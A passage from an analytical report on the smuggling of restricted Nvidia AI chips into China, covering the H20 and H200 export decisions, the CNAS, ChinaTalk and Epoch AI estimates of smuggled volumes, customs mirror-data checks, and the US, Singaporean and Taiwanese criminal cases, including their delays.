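In August, President Trump offered to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. To earn as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have had to raise its price by about 18 percent, which would have made the H20 a slightly less attractive alternative to smuggled chips. The legal basis was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for processing licence applications. Nvidia warned investors that the payment could lead to lawsuits.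 Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described the payment on 27 August as an "expectation" that the government had not yet put into a regulation.

By that date, some Chinese customers had licences but Nvidia had not shipped them a single H20. Any fall in demand for smuggled chips in July and August therefore came from buyers who were waiting for legal supplies. Kress thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, and the large orders never came, according to TrendForce. The government's 15 percent share of those sales would have been about $7.5 million.

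### China turns the H20 away

By then, the main obstacle to H20 sales was Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities sent notices to companies over the summer discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government or national security work. Officials asked whether Nvidia's chips contained back doors, after American politicians had discussed adding tracking or shut-off features to prevent smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, which were improving.

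In September, China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

Chinese customs officers then began strict checks at major ports, first for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds and later for every advanced chip that breached US export controls, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*. Until then, smugglers had faced little legal danger after leaving Southeast Asia. Chinese law let companies import the chips if they declared them and paid the taxes, and selling them inside China was not illegal. The new checks could have done more to make smuggling risky than anything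 BIS did that year, although Beijing's purpose was to promote its own chip industry.

The loss of the H20 would have tended to increase smuggling, while the port checks would have tended to reduce it. Companies that had been waiting for H20s could go back to the black market, buy from Huawei or rent chips abroad, but smugglers had to get past Chinese customs. Both changes would have raised the price of smuggled servers, so even good price data for the autumn would not show whether more or fewer were getting through. Epoch AI finds it unclear whether grey-market sales recovered once the H20s failed to arrive.

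## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

The Financial Times's estimate of $1 billion covered only three months of 2025. Analysts have to infer any annual total, and they have tried two methods, each of which depends on at least one number that nobody has measured. One is to estimate how many people sell smuggled chips in China and multiply by the average number of chips each of them sells. The other is to add up the chips in known cases and divide by the *detection rate*, the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists discover.

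### Sellers multiplied by sales

CNAS used the first method for 2024. In its main scenario, shell companies buy chips from resellers abroad and supply vendors in China. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors, and CNAS thought the true number could be half or double that, so it used a range of 38 to 150. It assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible totals.

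As a check on the middle of the spread, multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year, gives roughly 118,000 chips. CNAS also included a second scenario, in which up to ten real cloud companies act as fronts, but gave it only a 20 percent chance of operating alongside the first. The median for both scenarios together was about 140,000 chips.

The estimate of 140,000 chips depends mostly on how many chips each vendor is assumed to sell. The news reports that CNAS collected suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, or only 14,000 chips for 70 vendors. CNAS set the upper end of its assumed sales much higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more. That is reasonable, since one big seller can outweigh dozens of small ones, but a few reported deals therefore account for much of the difference between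 14,000 and 140,000.

As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. The sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. If the other sellers had similar stock, the listings would represent about 100,000 chips in December 2024. But few sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several vendors may have been advertising the same batch. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. It also says its model probably understates how difficult smuggling is, because the model concentrates on how smugglers could succeed.

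In October 2023, the same two researchers gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was 11 times that number.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, extends the estimate to 2025 with a similar simulation, counting each of the 140,000 chips as one H100. The simulation gives a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. Its 90 percent interval, which should contain the true figure nine times out of ten if the assumptions are right, runs from 176,000 to 565,000. The median was 240,000 before US prosecutors brought charges over Supermicro servers in March 2026, and that one indictment raised it by 30 percent.

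ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over both years together, with a range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. The ends of that range are the sums of the low ends and the high ends for each year. This overstates the uncertainty unless the errors in both years go in the same direction, which they may well do because both simulations rely on similar guesses.

In a companion article, Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI models need. Both articles reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The agreement is weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 16 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and even a large error in that share would not change the total much.

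### Epoch AI's list of known cases

In April 2026, Epoch AI combined both methods. It reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so estimates of diversion and resale should come to about the same total.

Epoch AI listed diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that appeared in indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI rounds to "almost 300,000". Roughly 90 percent of the computing power comes from two cases, Supermicro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, with 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI counted the 50,000 missing chips.

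Neither the Supermicro case nor the Megaspeed case proves that all the chips went to China. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but specify only $510 million worth as having reached China. In its simulation, Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall.

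Epoch AI then accounts for undiscovered smuggling. It sets the median detection rate at about 25 percent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It thinks the rate is higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A smuggler's risk of losing a shipment could still be close to zero, because investigators may discover the chips only after they are delivered.

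Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The table shows how the estimated number of smuggled chips changes with the detection rate if 300,000 H100-equivalents have been detected, before the model's other adjustments.

| Detection rate | Calculation | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 300,000 ÷ 0.10 | 3,000,000 |
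| 25 percent | 300,000 ÷ 0.25 | 1,200,000 |
| 60 percent | 300,000 ÷ 0.60 | 500,000 |
| 80 percent | 300,000 ÷ 0.80 | 375,000 |

The same evidence could thus mean that investigators have found most of the smuggling or only a small part of it.

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate is well below 1.2 million because it applies discounts. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro servers, half the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying that total by 80 percent to account for accuracy, then dividing by a 25 percent detection rate, gives about 610,000. The full simulation also discounts the smaller cases, and its median is about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

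### The resale estimate and the combined total

For resale, Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales in 2024. For 2025, when fewer reporters counted vendors, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also changed the simulation so that each vendor's sales vary separately, but the whole market also moves up or down together. This is a compromise between giving every vendor the same randomly chosen sales figure, which would make the total swing too widely, and varying each vendor's sales independently, which would make the total look too certain because high and low values would cancel out.

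Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling, and reporters are unlikely to find them. Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors or brokers, so it adds 22 chips for every 100 in the vendor model. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then combines the two estimates by taking weighted averages of random draws from each. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

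The combined median is closer to 700,000, the estimate with less weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and a very high draw from either one raises the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, because extreme draws from the two estimates seldom coincide. That narrowing is justified only if the estimates have separate sources of error, but they share some. Five cases appear in both lists, including the large orders that helped set the range for vendors' sales, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows.

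The table gives Epoch AI's annual figures alongside the earlier ones as Epoch AI reports them, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
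| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The CNAS figure for 2024 is lower in H100-equivalents than in chips because about a third of the chips in its model were older A100s. ChinaTalk ignored this difference when it calculated its total.

The three estimates have fairly close medians, but they are partly based on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Epoch AI's median implies that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the upper end of its interval implies more than half.

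### Checks against trade records

Researchers can use customs records to check estimates without guessing about vendors. The exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment, so researchers can compare the two "mirror" figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an analysis from September 2026.

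Smuggling could produce such a gap. Chinese law allowed buyers to import the chips, so they had little reason to lie about them. The sender had a strong reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian and American officials. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 chips, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the two years.

Mirror figures also disagree for innocent reasons:

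- Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, while exporters leave them out.
- A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January.
- One country may classify goods as servers and the other as computer parts.
- Chinese customs record where goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong who sends it on to Shenzhen, China may count it as a Malaysian import while Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong.
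- Export statistics may leave out goods that only pass through a country's ports or free-trade zones.

The sixfold difference is much larger than freight and timing normally cause. Indirect routes and goods in transit could explain much more of it. Many servers also contain no restricted chips, so part of the $3.8 billion may have been legal trade. But the comparison misses smugglers who misdescribe their goods to customs at both ends or who use other countries. Epoch AI calls the pattern only "consistent with" smuggling.

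Shipments into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and buyers were hurrying to import equipment before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. That month's shipments were worth half as much as all the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years, so a large share of the equipment may have stayed in Malaysia.

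Researchers can also look for individual shipments. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) had earlier found six shipments worth $642,060, some of which may be among the 50.

The C4ADS total is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures, because it includes only chips explicitly named in records. One Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the traffic may be innocent, according to the same article, because a chip may cross several borders for testing before it reaches a customer, and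 Vietnam has testing facilities. Testing less convincingly explains the chips that went on to Hong Kong, especially as some of the records had suspiciously round values and no weight or freight cost.

C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. As with earlier procurement records, some of the chips may predate the controls. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) include four A100s and a tender for A800s that had not yet led to a contract.

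Chips released after the ban leave less doubt about smuggling, because nobody could have imported them before it. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 B300 chips, a model that came out long after the ban, on the company's network. However, Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, and the total number smuggled cannot be estimated from 32 chips.

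### Nvidia's denials

In response to Lava's findings in October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion", less than half of one percent in recent court cases. The spokesperson called this "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power.

Nvidia did not say what total its percentage was based on. It may have meant the "tens of millions" of its chips in service in approved countries. If that total were 30 million, for example, half a percent would be 150,000 chips, almost as many as on Epoch AI's list. Both figures could then be right. But court cases include only smuggling that investigators have discovered, and a tiny share of Nvidia's sales can be a large share of the chips China has.

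GZERO Media reports in *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously insisted that AI servers were too big to smuggle. On 3 December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

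Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the total on Epoch AI's list would fall by about 40 percent, to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

### Newer figures for 2026

No published estimate for 2026 comes with as full an explanation of its method as Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. US officials believe that smugglers have brought in more than 115,000 restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Dozens of data centres under construction in western China could together hold 115,000 chips. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher estimates.

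Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that 276,000 chips will be smuggled in 2026, or 4 percent of what American chip companies planned to produce. The institute uses this assumption to compare export policies.

The highest estimate is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It did not explain how it converted chips into power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides this figure by the power rating of a single chip and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. The B200s would be equivalent to more than 3 million H100s, about twice the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of each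 server and its cooling, at roughly 1.6 kilowatts per H100, the total would be about 940,000 H100s.

Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that one Megaspeed executive helped smuggle about 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the company's known imports, which by November 2025 included at least 136,000 chips and were worth at least $4.6 billion. For the higher figure to be right, Megaspeed must have bought many more chips afterwards, or the total must include chips it did not import itself.

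### Whether smuggling grew

The best evidence that smuggling grew comes from outside the models. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large H100 operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters from The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Closer press attention may explain some of the apparent growth, but smuggling almost certainly increased between 2023 and 2024.

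The change from 2024 to 2025 is less clear. Epoch AI's median estimate rises by 66 percent when measured in chips but triples when measured in H100-equivalents. More than half of the growth in computing power therefore comes from smugglers switching to better chips. The intervals for the number of chips overlap so much that the number may have fallen.

Epoch AI also divides its estimates by quarter, but the quarterly pattern comes largely from its assumptions. For 2024, it spreads the annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier, which puts 18 percent of the estimated smuggling in the first quarter and 33 percent in the last. For 2025, it sets a higher ceiling for big sellers during the H20 ban (40,000 chips a year instead of 12,000), which tends to raise the estimates for those months regardless of how many chips were actually smuggled. The quarterly figures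 are therefore not independent evidence that demand from the ban drove smuggling.

Epoch AI uses the same range of detection rates for both years, so changes in enforcement can also distort the comparison. If smugglers brought in 400,000 chips each year, and investigators discovered 20 percent of them in the first year and 30 percent in the second, the known cases would rise from 80,000 chips to 120,000. Dividing both by 25 percent would give 320,000 and 480,000, a 50 percent increase even though smuggling had not changed. Delays in detection have the opposite effect, making recent smuggling look smaller because investigators have had less time to discover it. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025, for example, was still rising in March 2026.

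## Criminal cases and the delay between smuggling and charges

The main American criminal cases over smuggled AI chips became public between August 2025 and October 2026. Most of the shipments involved took place between 2023 and mid-2025, so the cases are better evidence of how the trade worked in those years than of how it worked at the time of the arrests.

### What defendants have admitted and what they deny

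In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and Hsu's company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

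The charges against two other people were still unproven when the department announced the case in December 2025. Benlin Yuan runs the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that Yuan organised inspections of mislabelled chips and discussed what false story to tell officials who had detained a shipment. They allege that Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, directed the relabelling.

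The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), a Californian company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The three allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, then sent them on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department puts a value only on the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, treats the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

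The buyers made a fifth of their two years' purchases in about three weeks. The H20 ban had just taken effect, and the Diffusion Rule's caps on Southeast Asian countries were due on 15 May. Either could have made the buyers hurry, though the large orders may just have happened to arrive then.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The four counts were conspiracies to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, plus obstruction of justice (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Sun's plea is not in itself evidence against Liaw or Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court. The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that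 Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them.

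Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian computer seller EarthMade, faces charges over more than $300 million worth of servers. He allegedly gave American manufacturers false information about who would receive the servers, then sent them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official also alleges that Lui sold to the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the court record listed no lawyer for Lui at the time of the arrest.

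Two smaller cases came earlier. In August 2025, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions, a three-person California company, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In November 2025, they charged four people with using a front company called Janford Realtor to send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that one of the four, Brian Raymond, allegedly received $2 million as a supplier.

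### Megaspeed

In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with 50,000 chips unaccounted for. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

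Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out this chronology, which comes from a joint statement the two departments issued on 16 November 2026. The departments announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article critical of the Commerce Department in a conservative outlet, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company listed for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, made a similar complaint in a letter reported by MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

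Investigators sometimes delay a public listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That could explain caution in 2024, but it is a poor explanation after June 2025, because agents had by then questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in person. A listing would also have given legal force to what was otherwise one supplier's private decision. BIS announced its rule on remote access on the day of the joint statement or the day before, but it did not settle what should happen to Megaspeed.

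### Cases in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, before American prosecutors had announced any of the cases above. Its authorities later held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers. RedState reports that two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington. American officials usually depend on Asian governments for evidence, but in this case Singapore apparently had difficulty getting help from the United States.

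In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Taiwanese investigators also searched six people's homes in an inquiry linked to Supermicro. According to some reports, they also raided the company's offices. Supermicro denies that it was raided and says it gave the investigators access to employees' computers.

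### How long charges take

The table compares the dates of the alleged conduct with the dates the charges became public. The last column gives the delay from the midpoint of the conduct, since some schemes lasted for years.

| Case | Conduct | First dated official action | Charges public | Delay from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | Office search, about a week before the charges | August 2025 | 17 months |
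| Janford Realtor | From 2023 | None before the charges | November 2025 | Unclear |
| Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | Hsu's guilty plea, October 2025 | December 2025 | 10 months |
| Supermicro | October 2023 to 2025 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 | March 2026 | 16 months |
| Lui | 2023 to 2024 | Indictment, September 2026 | October 2026 | 33 months |
| Megaspeed | Not disclosed | Inquiry opened, 2024 | None by mid-November 2026 | At least 22 months since the inquiry opened |

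The ALX dates are from PC Gamer, and the Supermicro start and inspection dates are from 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report on the indictment. Investigators probably started work earlier than the third column suggests. In Gatekeeper, for example, they must have been investigating before Hsu agreed to plead guilty.

The four measurable delays average 19 months. The sample is small, and the true average is probably longer because slow investigations that have not yet led to charges are missing. NDTV Profit reports that Lui's alleged conspiracy continued until at least mid-August. If that means August 2026, part of the alleged conduct was recent, which could lower the average, although the shipments prosecutors describe were not recent.

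Charges can also come faster. Nvidia started selling B300s only in 2025, so the Taiwanese indictments probably came within about a year of the shipments.

The American smuggling cases made public in 2025 covered roughly $200 million worth of chips and servers. Those made public in 2026 covered between $810 million and $2.8 billion, depending on whether one counts the Supermicro servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 or everything the intermediary bought. This increase doesn't show that smuggling rose in 2026, because prosecutors have described no shipments from 2026 in either of that year's cases.

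Suppose that smuggling is worth 100 a year, triples for one year and then falls back. Prosecutors bring charges over a tenth of each year's smuggling, half of them one year later and half two years later. In the boom year, they bring charges over goods worth 10, the same as before. In each of the next two years, they bring charges over goods worth 20. Charges therefore double after smuggling has returned to normal, without any change in enforcement.

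Servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, during the H20 ban. The charges came in March 2026, eight months after Washington reversed the ban and two months after BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some older chips. The arrests may still have frightened traders in 2026 and helped to push up prices, but the alleged smuggling took place under different market conditions.

The delay also makes it harder to deprive smugglers of their revenue. In Gatekeeper, officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, about a third of the value of the goods involved. They could do so partly because the chips passed through American warehouses. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the servers had already reached China before inspectors came looking for them.

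### How investigators found the cases

The Megaspeed inquiry began with what the departments call "proactive monitoring", and investigators then turned to the records of its supplier, Nvidia. This order was sensible because Nvidia's records could show purchases made through other companies, which Megaspeed might have left out of its own account, and requesting them did not require a foreign government's help. But investigators did not ask Nvidia until May 2025, at least four months after the inquiry opened.

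People inside a smuggling network can reveal more than sales records do. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News, a local outlet in Texas. Agents arrested Yuan and Gong within eight weeks of Hsu's plea. The timing suggests Hsu may have helped, though agents could already have had enough evidence. In the ALX case, agents searched the office and seized phones containing messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade the law, the Department of Justice alleges.

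Supermicro's compliance staff audited the intermediary in August 2025, and a Commerce official inspected it that December. Both times, the defendants allegedly presented non-working replicas of the servers. The December inspection still produced evidence, because surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. Sun's guilty plea includes obstruction of justice. A site check that fails to find missing chips can help prove that a suspect lied about them, but only if investigators learn of the deception. Without the recordings, BIS could have counted the December check as a successful verification.

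Payments can also point to smuggling. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally buy AI servers for their own use. EarthMade's bank was better placed to notice these payments than the manufacturers that sold to EarthMade, which would not have seen where the money came from.

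### What the sellers could have noticed

BIS's red flags of May 2025 include a buyer that cannot confirm its data centre has enough power, cooling or space. At about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 would need roughly 220 megawatts, including 80 megawatts for the 50,000 that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites. Power on this scale requires grid connections and contracts that a supplier can ask to see.

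The same test applies to Supermicro's customer. At $300,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would use more than 100 megawatts. Yet the audit took place at a rented warehouse. A company loses money when it keeps thousands of scarce servers in boxes, though it may have good reason to store them while it waits for a building or a power connection. The supplier could have asked where and when the servers would be switched on.

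The customer's size was another reason to look closely. It provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Supermicro also had a history of weak controls. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over concerns about them, Jacobs notes.

Supermicro says a few people deceived it, and prosecutors' allegations largely support this. The defendants allegedly prepared false records to win internal approval for the orders and staged the replicas to fool the company's compliance staff. But one of them was a Supermicro director and its senior vice president for business development. Shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

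Critics of Nvidia focus on Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list, and asks whether the list covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. If Nvidia blocked only the parent company, a subsidiary could have kept ordering. The list would also have had little effect if distributors were free to sell chips they already held to Megaspeed.

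Nvidia replies that its work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions. Maruccia reports that the company calls its controls "rigorous" and says they cover second-hand sales of older chips. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has also said the company found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

To its credit, Nvidia cut Megaspeed off while the government was imposing no restriction of its own, but it did so only the month after investigators had asked for its sales records. Legal 500 notes that the joint statement gives no reason for Nvidia's decision, so the request may have prompted it. Nvidia's claim to track second-hand sales is also hard to reconcile with the missing 50,000 chips, since the company either does not know where they are or knows and has not told the public.

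There is also a reported personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. According to MeriTalk, Nvidia opened an independent investigation into the national security concerns raised in news reports, and Jensen Huang promised to cooperate. The relationship makes Nvidia's own judgement about Megaspeed less reassuring, but it does not show that Nvidia knowingly supplied a smuggler.

Missing a warning sign does not by itself amount to the knowledge the law requires. As of early December 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Nvidia nor Supermicro.

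### Seventeen defendants

The departments also said in the joint statement that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*). They did not name the cases. The five American cases described above involve 13 people and one company, Hao Global, which would leave three defendants for the sixth.

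The total reaches "billions of dollars" only because of the Supermicro case; the other four cases add up to about half a billion. The three Supermicro defendants, out of 17 in all, account for more than 80 percent of the known value if one counts everything the intermediary bought, or about half if one counts only the $510 million. Because the cases differ so much in size, the number of defendants is a poor measure of the quantity smuggled.

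The number of cases is better evidence of more enforcement. None of the cases in WorldECR's account of BIS's successes up to December 2024 concerned AI chips. Since then, prosecutors have brought cases against executives as well as small traders. But part of the increase comes from working through a backlog. Lui's alleged shipments, for example, took place while BIS was concentrating on Russia.

The interviews with traders show that smuggling had also grown by 2024. The charges against the 17 defendants add little to that evidence, because prosecutors could have brought the same charges if smuggling had stayed constant since 2023 and investigators had only recently started looking.

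Whether the risk to smugglers has risen depends on how much of the trade these cases cover. Assuming $37,500 per chip, the five cases represent about 27,000 to 80,000 chips, or 6 to 18 percent of the roughly 450,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025. The comparison is crude because Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain and relies partly on the Supermicro case, but it suggests that most smuggled chips have not led to an American prosecution.

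Punishments have been slow to follow. On 12 June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of the two in the ALX case, which the same prosecutors' office brought. The sentence is far below the 20-year maximum. The extra day allows the defendant to earn time off for good behaviour, which federal inmates can do only if their sentence is longer than a year.

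Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, with sentencing set for February 2026. Sun will be sentenced on 8 September 2027, about 28 months after the spring 2025 shipments and almost four years after the alleged scheme began.

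## Licensed H200 sales, Chinese import limits and black-market prices in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which the Chinese government had just rejected. Few H200s reached China in 2026, however, so legal sales did not draw buyers away from smugglers as larger sales should have. Black-market prices rose to several times their level of a year earlier.

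### The January 2026 rule

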